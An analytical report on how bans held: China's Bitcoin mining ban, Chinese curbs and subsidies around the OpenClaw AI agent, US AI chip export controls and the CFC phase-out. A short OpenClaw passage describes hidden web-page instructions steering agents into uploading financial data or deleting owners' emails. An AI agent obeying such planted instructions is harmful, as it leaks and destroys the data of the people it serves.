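Between April and August 2021, the American share of world cryptocurrency mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 6.8 to about 11 percent. Much of the increase came from China, with 46 percent of the total, dropping out of the data. That alone would have nearly doubled every other country's share, and brought the United States to 31 percent, even if no machines had moved abroad.

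Growth in absolute computing power is better evidence that mining moved. American mining grew from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 EH/s in August and 71 EH/s in January 2022. It was already growing faster than the rest of the network before the crackdown, so not all of the increase came from China. Mining in Kazakhstan peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021, then fell as the country's electricity supply failed and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones.

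The move may have defeated one purpose of the ban. In the rainy season of 2020, up to 61 percent of Chinese mining took place in Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower. The Cambridge centre cites research suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental damage worldwide. China may still have reduced its own energy use and emissions, as the NDRC had promised.

### The recovery by late 2025

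China had 14 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining power at the end of October 2025, the third-largest share, according to Hashrate Index, a tracking service cited in Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. CryptoQuant, a data company, put the share at 15 to 20 percent. Reuters presents this as a rebound from zero, but the Cambridge figures show China with 21 percent in January 2022, seven months after the crackdown, so its share was probably lower in 2025 than it was then.

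But the amount of mining was much larger because the whole network had grown. The network's computing power was about 1,083 EH/s in October 2025, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026). Fourteen percent of that is about 150 EH/s, more than twice the estimate for China before the ban. This comparison is rough because the two series come from different trackers. Energy use also rose by less than computing power, because newer machines do more calculations with the same electricity.

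Reuters gives several causes. A miner in Xinjiang said that much of the region's electricity cannot reach other provinces, so people use it for mining. A source at a mining-machine maker said that local governments short of cash had built too many data centres, leaving a surplus of power and computing capacity. Bitcoin mining needs specialised machines, so an empty data centre mainly offers a miner a building with cooling and a power supply, rather than the AI chips that Chinese companies struggle to buy under American export controls. Bitcoin's price also reached a record in October. In terms of Becker's condition, the gain from evasion had risen, and the chance of a penalty seems to have fallen, at least in places with spare power.

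Sales of mining machines support the account. Canaan, the second-largest manufacturer, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. Making and selling the machines is legal there, although running them is not. A source told Reuters that China's share of Canaan's revenue passed 50 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Canaan attributed its growing Chinese sales partly to that year's uncertainty over American tariffs, which had disrupted its American sales. Some of the 2025 increase may therefore reflect a weaker American market rather than more mining in China.

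In December 2025 Jack Kong, a mining executive, claimed that a new crackdown centred on Xinjiang had taken at least 400,000 machines offline. The network's computing power fell by about 8 percent. But *Apakah 'tindakan keras' penambangan terbaru China hanya banyak FUD?*, a commentary republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, notes that North American pools lost about twice as much power as Chinese ones and that most pools had nearly recovered by 18 December. These pool figures are weak evidence either way, because a pool's members may run their machines in other countries. Some miners may also have switched off for a few days to avoid inspectors.

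Eight central government departments issued a new circular on 6 February 2026 (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026, *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns*). It replaced the 2021 notice on trading but kept most of its wording, according to two lawyers at the firm Han Kun (廖 and 夏, 2026, *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*). Under the circular, the authorities must still find and close existing mines and allow no new ones. Liu Honglin, a Chinese lawyer, had told Reuters the previous November that he expected the government to loosen its policy gradually instead, because it could never stop such a profitable business completely.

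By April 2026, Hashrate Index put China's share at 12 percent. The new circular may have contributed to the fall from 14 percent, but Bitcoin's price had also dropped, and miners in many countries were switching off older machines. The ban remains in law, but nearly five years after it began, China was still the third-largest mining country.

### The warnings about OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free program that lets an AI model operate a person's computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025. It contains no model of its own, as Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’*. The user connects it to a model and to email, calendars and messaging apps, and it then works through tasks by itself. Chinese users called this "raising a lobster", after the program's logo, and in March 2026 nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers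 install it.

OpenClaw is risky because it reads private data, takes in material from strangers and can send messages. For example, an attacker can hide instructions on a web page, and the agent may follow them. Some agents have uploaded financial information in this way, and others have deleted their owners' emails.

Central government bodies responded within weeks, mostly through unpublished notices. The best account is a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, published in The Star as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). In early March, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations so that their superiors could check and perhaps remove them. Certain employees could not install it even on personal phones that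 used the office network, and one source said this ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval. The measures therefore combined bans with permit systems, and they applied to parts of the state rather than to the public.

Guidance for everyone else was public but did not forbid OpenClaw. Through a vulnerability database it runs, the industry ministry told users to install only the latest official version, give it as few permissions as possible and keep its activity logs on. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the ministry singled out connections to messaging apps, which could let the agent read and delete too many files. The main selling point of QClaw, Tencent's version for ordinary users, was remote control through the messaging app WeChat, and Tencent kept offering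 QClaw for months.

Some institutions went further on their own. TechCentral's *OpenClaw fever grips China* reports that brokerages, universities and government agencies banned employees from installing OpenClaw after the regulators' warnings.

### What the local governments offered

The Longgang district of Shenzhen published ten draft measures on 7 March (深圳市龙岗区, 2026). The district would pay companies up to 40 percent of the cost of buying or building OpenClaw agents, with a limit of 2 million yuan (about $290,000) a year for each company. Developers who contribute important code or build useful add-ons could receive up to the same amount. The district would also cover 30 percent of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device with the agent installed. A further 10 million yuan for one-person companies would be an equity investment, giving the district part ownership, although Gordon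 describes it as a grant.

Other places followed within days. Zhang's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* and Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* report those places' terms.

| Local government | What it proposed | Largest support for one recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | Part of the cost of agents; awards for code; three months of free computing | 10 million yuan, as equity |
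| Wuxi National Hi-Tech District | Grants to cloud platforms that install OpenClaw free; awards for robots and quality inspection | 5 million yuan |
| Hefei High-Tech Zone | Computing vouchers; data subsidies; public services in which to test agents | 10 million yuan |
| Changshu | Installation and training; anonymised government data; housing | 6 million yuan |

The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies* counts at least seven local governments with such programmes. Qianhai, another part of Shenzhen, included OpenClaw in the computing platform it promised to one-person companies. Its undated measures also offer these companies access to the international internet, which China blocks for most people, so the local government was advertising an exemption from a much older restriction.

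These sums were maximum offers. Longgang and Wuxi were still collecting comments on their drafts in March, and Longgang had left the starting date blank. The published accounts do not record how much any district paid.

Local governments acted partly out of fear of falling behind. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia (*OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*) that many of the moves followed a trend. Her province had little basis for an AI industry, she said, but "you have to talk about AI all the time" or appear to lag. Her city was also preparing OpenClaw policies.

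### Were the subsidies defiance?

Local support for OpenClaw mostly did not conflict with the central notices, which restricted what state employees could install at work. The notices did not cover a private start-up in Longgang that sold a customer-service agent to a private retailer, so the district could pay for the agent without contradicting them.

The local governments could claim to be following central policy. The national AI Plus programme aims to put AI to use throughout the economy. CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers* presents the subsidies as a direct response to the government's annual work report, which had just mentioned AI agents for the first time. According to *China's OpenClaw boom*, a state-backed computing network also gave each OpenClaw user 10 million tokens (the units in which companies charge for AI models)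 free for two weeks. The same article says that there was no unified central policy and that the authorities seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments.

The two policies did overlap inside local government. Around 7 March, Shenzhen's Futian district launched an agent for its own staff, built on a localised version of OpenClaw. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the agent checks seven types of document for a health permit within minutes, a task that used to take officials up to a day. Longgang's draft listed government services among the fields eligible for project awards, and its subsidy for buying agents did not exclude state-owned companies. Baptista reports in *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* that a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission held an OpenClaw training session for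 thousands of people.

Futian may still have complied. Some of the notices allowed use with approval, and the company that built the district's agent said the agent ran on a government network with existing security controls. China Daily, a state newspaper, praised the project two days after Bloomberg reported the restrictions, which it probably would not have done if the project had defied them. It is not public whether Futian had received a notice or asked for approval.

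### After the boom

Interest in OpenClaw fell quickly, for reasons that had little to do with the restrictions. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that by early April many people had found that setting up an agent took too much time, skill and money. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that weekly downloads worldwide peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and were back to their pre-boom level by the end of August. It attributes the decline to competing agents and to Anthropic's decision to stop people using Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, which roughly doubled those users' costs.

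China reportedly overtook the United States in OpenClaw users in March. By September the United States again had more copies running, according to Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*. On 24 September Tencent announced that it would close QClaw on 24 December 2026. Most people had tried the free product and stopped using it, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), an article on the news site Phoenix. Worries about leaked files played a part, but Tencent's main reason was that WorkBuddy, its OpenClaw product for businesses, was more likely to make money. Tencent offered to move QClaw's users to WorkBuddy.

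### How far central control reached

The mining ban is a better test of central control than the OpenClaw restrictions, because it applied to everyone and outsiders measured the result. In 2021 the central government shut down most of a large industry within weeks, which few governments could have done. But it could not keep the industry closed once Bitcoin's price rose and regions had electricity they could not otherwise sell.

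The evidence does not establish that local governments defied the ban. None of the people Reuters quoted described an official who had approved a mine. Local complicity is plausible, since a large mine uses enough electricity for a local power company to notice, and a county with an empty data centre gains from a paying tenant. But small sites off the grid can escape detection even when inspectors try to enforce the ban. Distinguishing complicity from failure to detect mines would require inspection records or electricity data from the counties where miners work, and neither is public.

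The OpenClaw case provides much less evidence about whether local governments obey central restrictions. Nobody has published how many state offices had installed the program in March or how many removed it, so compliance with the notices is unknown. The central government never told local governments to stop subsidising private firms, so their subsidies are not evidence that they would have ignored such an order.

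An order banning private use of OpenClaw would have met more resistance later than at the start. If Longgang had by then taken shares in dozens of one-person companies that depended on OpenClaw, the ban would have cost the district its investment as well as tax revenue. Demand for OpenClaw collapsed before the central government had to choose between its security warnings and its policy of spreading AI.

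## American export controls on AI chips

The United States cannot inspect data centres in China the way China can inspect Bitcoin mines on its own territory. To keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, it therefore has to control the firms that design, make and sell them, above all Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. It has required licences for these sales since October 2022, and has since tightened the controls three times and twice allowed sales it had previously blocked.

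### How the thresholds worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said it imposed the first controls because advanced computing is used in weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explains that the chip controls applied only to China and that the bureau would normally refuse a licence.

Chipmakers release new products every year, so the bureau defined the controlled chips by measurements instead of names. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. One was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit.

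The other limit was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) puts the limit at 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later reduced the link speed of its newer H100 as well and called that version the H800. Both were legal to sell to China because they stayed below one of the two limits. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

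The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. CSET's *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* notes that it dropped the link-speed test, the one Nvidia had designed around, and added a test of performance density, which is a chip's performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could make up for weaker chips by combining many small ones. Using the figures in Export Compliance Daily, a data-centre chip came under control if it met any of these conditions:

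- performance of at least 4,800;
- performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6;
- performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its performance was 32 points below the threshold for the second condition, and its density was too low for the third. The table uses approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications.

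| Chip | Performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Controlled; case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

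The H20 was poor for training models but good for running them. A chip has to read much of the model from its memory to produce each word, so memory speed often matters more than calculating speed. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, and the 2023 limits did not cover memory.

A published threshold lets companies know what they may sell, but it also lets chip designers build products that fall just within the limit. Nvidia broke no rule with any of the three chips. Yet the H800 gave Chinese developers most of what the 2022 controls were supposed to deny them, and the US government took about a year to react.

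### The H20 and the 15 percent share

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia in an "is informed" letter, like the one it sent Anthropic a year later, that selling the H20 to China now required a licence. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory or link speed, which the thresholds had left out. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

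The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences. In August President Trump confirmed that, in exchange for the licences, Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by arguing that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. His argument supports allowing the sales, but it doesn't explain the payment to the Treasury, which did not reduce any risk the H20 posed to national security. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export control law forbids charging for licence applications.

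The arrangement raised very little money. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance and more than three times the 2023 limit. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

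The Commerce Department put the change into a rule in January 2026. Instead of presuming that it would refuse a licence, it would now judge each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
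- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of the quantity sold for use in the United States;
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips;
- the government would collect a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

The tariff replaced the earlier share of revenue. It applies to chips arriving from factories in Taiwan, so the government can call it a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, even though the chips are only passing through the United States.

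The government used its new discretion to approve nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a House committee and cited in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. An exemption on that scale can amount to a reversal, but hardly any of the approved chips shipped.

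### How Beijing held back the H200

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the American government had by then licensed a growing group of buyers.

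The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its technology companies to use domestic chips and withheld permission to import most of the H200s. In August it let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent take their first deliveries. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious alternative, but it lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

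Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that by early November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before the halt.

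Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure, which includes other chips of the H200's generation, is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Divided among that many chips, it comes to $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not counted most of those chips as sold that quarter, or the estimate is too high.

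The American ban on the H200 ended in January, but Chinese companies gained little from this for most of the year. Washington approved hundreds of thousands of chips in the first half of 2026, but so few were delivered that the controls would have looked strict judging by deliveries alone.

### Nvidia's argument and the case against it

National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening* describes Huang's argument that the controls give Huawei and other Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips while shutting American firms out of the world's second-largest economy. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. Kessler made a milder version of the argument in defending the H200 rule, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

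Opponents of chip sales argue that Chinese developers lack computing power most, so selling it to them helps both China's companies and its armed forces. Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made this argument against the H20 in a letter to Lutnick in July 2025. Critics of selling the H200 added that it would erode America's lead in AI.

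The two sides disagree mainly about what a Chinese company does when it cannot buy from Nvidia. If it buys a Huawei chip instead, the ban barely reduces China's computing power and gives Huawei a customer. If Huawei has already sold everything it can make, the company goes without. Prices in late 2026 suggest that Chinese companies were short of chips from every source. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that an eight-chip H200 server sold in China for about $900,000 by late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer Alibaba had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that needs no licence, for over $35 billion.

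Beijing's import restrictions support Huang's argument, though. A government is unlikely to turn away scarce chips unless it believes they would take customers from its own manufacturers. Both sides may be right about different periods. An H200 sold in 2026 adds to China's computing power, but one sold after Huawei has expanded its factories might mostly replace a Chinese chip.

### The bills in Congress

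Nvidia had a stronger reason to lobby than any of its opponents, which fits Olson's account of a group of one. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia led a campaign, backed by the White House, that removed the measure from the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him.

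Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House version would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and would let Congress block them by joint resolution. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version in January by 42 votes to 2. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to block a sale the president wanted. The notice requirement might matter more than the power to block exports, because the public learned of the 900,000 approved chips only months afterwards.

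According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a scandal improved the bill's prospects. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later at Trump's urging.

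On 3 December, shortly before Huang appeared at a Senate hearing, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to add three bills to the defence package. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little. The three are the AI OVERWATCH Act; the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track where some chips are; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. None was yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wanted the military spending.

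Nvidia had defeated a similar measure a year earlier, when few voters were following the issue. By December 2026, its lobbying gave senators of both parties a reason to support controls.

### How many chips smugglers moved

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. At a hearing in December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

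The best-known estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist started from reported cases and made assumptions about how much smuggling went unreported. The highest plausible figure is tens of times the lowest, so the median is more useful as an order of magnitude than as a count.

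Prosecutions show that the illegal trade is large, though its total size can't be worked out from them. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that the defendants had exported or tried to export. The same day, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over a scheme that they said involved about $2.5 billion of servers. They did not charge the company.

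That one case allegedly involved servers worth more than ten times the annual budget of the agency that enforces the controls. Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security $235 million for 2026, up from $191 million, and besides chips the bureau has to police exports of goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. CNAS researchers pointed out that it had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

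The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement can be slow, though the company's guilt remains unproven. Authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for over two years when the Commerce Department blacklisted it in late November 2026, according to Head Topics. Nvidia says it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Nvidia's own checks also drew criticism. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to two House committees on 2 December. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of one of them, said afterwards that the company had the controls of a video game chip maker, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports. Huang told senators that Nvidia was strengthening its safeguards, and its board had created a committee in November to oversee export compliance.

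The more the controls restrict supply, the higher the price of a server in China and the more a smuggler gains from each one. Under Becker's condition, the penalty or the chance of detection would have to rise with the price to keep deterrence constant. By late October 2026, a server with Blackwell chips, a newer generation that the United States still bars from China, sold there for about $3 million.

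### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in other countries. From the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's leading importers of American AI chips, buying far more than the size of their economies would suggest. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that supplied computing power to China. The chips did not enter China, and the companies involved appeared to be acting legally.

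In October 2023 the government had already extended the controls to chips going abroad for companies headquartered in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop such companies from training models in foreign data centres. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Lawyers later cited this view against the ban on Fable 5.

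The January 2025 rule on model weights would also have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, days before it was due to take effect. For the next year and a half, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy the chips for their data centres without a licence.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit uses the same measure as the 2022 threshold, added up over all the chips, and equals about 750 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would total about 32 million units, so renting a cluster of that size would exceed the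 limit.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre in Malaysia that bought chips for local banks may need a licence to rent them later to a Chinese AI developer. Suppliers must keep evidence of who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever their purpose, except those to American companies that report monthly.

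The rule also gives operators that already serve restricted customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website displays. A Chinese shopping site may therefore keep renting chips in Thailand to recommend products, but a supplier would have to find out whether the site was also using them to train a language model.

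It is uncertain how firmly the government will apply the rule. The bureau stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The bureau claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but it would have difficulty punishing anyone for past rentals because its own guidance on cloud computing suggested they were legal.

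The controls are also part of a wider negotiation with China. A trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new rule. Under the truce, the United States has already suspended one export control, which would extend its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The H200 permission also came after a meeting with Xi. China can bargain for the removal of the chip controls, whereas city councils and courts decided what happened to the bans on police cameras and on Claude.

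The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, a strict rule costs Nvidia much less than its lobbying suggests, at least while demand exceeds supply.

### Did leaky controls still work?

Export controls can reduce the total number of AI chips that reach China even if many are smuggled in. CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Microsoft alone bought more than three times as many Nvidia chips of the H100's generation that year, about 485,000 by the research firm Omdia's estimate. But the number smuggled is large compared with China's own production. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

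Measurements of China's total computing power are poor. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset and China 15 percent. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners disclose little. The figures also include computing power that China acquired before the controls or through the H800, so they do not show how much of the gap the controls caused.

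Chinese developers have repeatedly complained of chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to its being trained with less computing power than leading rivals. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more to research. Executives who want the controls lifted have a reason to exaggerate the shortages, but a company gains little by admitting in a technical paper that its product is weaker.

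The high prices of late 2026 prove that chips were scarce in China, but not that American controls were the only cause. Beijing was keeping hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the mainland at the time, even though Washington was willing to license them. American policy explains the scarcity of Blackwell chips much better than that of H200s.

The official purpose of the controls was to limit China's military, and no published estimate measures how much military work they prevented. The chip shortage does not settle whether they achieved that purpose, because an army needs far fewer chips than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and could obtain what it wanted while commercial developers went short.

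One argument against the controls is that they helped Chinese chipmakers. James says domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market by August 2026. Shay Boloor, an investment strategist quoted by Sen, argues that restrictions give Chinese suppliers a captive market and a stronger reason to replace foreign technology. The controls probably sped this up, but they did not start it, because Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2022. Beijing also kept protecting that industry after Washington allowed H200 sales, so Nvidia did not regain its market.

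Separate American controls on chipmaking equipment and on the high-speed memory that AI chips need limit how fast Chinese manufacturers can expand production, even when demand is strong. These controls also have gaps, since ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, still expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act would close some of those gaps.

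## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a ban that largely held

DuPont, an American chemical company, fought limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), one of its most successful products, for over a decade. CFCs are gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. DuPont later supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 international treaty against CFCs, and announced that it would stop making them. Nvidia, by contrast, was still lobbying against limits on its chip sales in late 2026.

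Jehn (2026) notes that 197 countries have adopted the Montreal Protocol, including every country that ever produced significant amounts of ozone-depleting substances. The International Science Council cites estimates from computer models that the protocol will prevent about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. Some production and use continued through exemptions and evasion, both of which are much better documented than they are for most AI bans.

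### Why producers fought the limits

Early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and leaks killed several people. CFCs, developed in General Motors' laboratories in the 1920s, were cheap and non-toxic. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, to clean electronics and to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

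DuPont then had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report that DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed over 200,000 Americans. The company also pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. The case study *Du Pont*, which is hostile to the company, quotes it as saying in 1979 that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion.

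Some large buyers of CFCs acted before lawmakers did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. The United States then restricted CFCs in aerosols, while European governments did not. American CFC producers were left with too many factories and could not raise their prices for more than a decade.

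In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users to oppose this, but the lobby hardly had to campaign, because the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to new rules and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to 2–4 percent. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes.

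### Three explanations for DuPont's change of position

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFC production. It supported the 1987 protocol, which required a 50 percent cut by 2000, and in March 1988 announced that it would phase out its CFCs completely.

DuPont attributed these decisions to science. The 1988 announcement came less than a week after an expert panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and a DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. But the company had first changed direction in 1986, before aircraft measurements confirmed that chlorine was causing the Antarctic hole. Science influenced that first decision, because DuPont's own scientists had calculated that year that growing CFC production would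 cause significant ozone loss. At that time, however, the company wanted only to stop production from growing.

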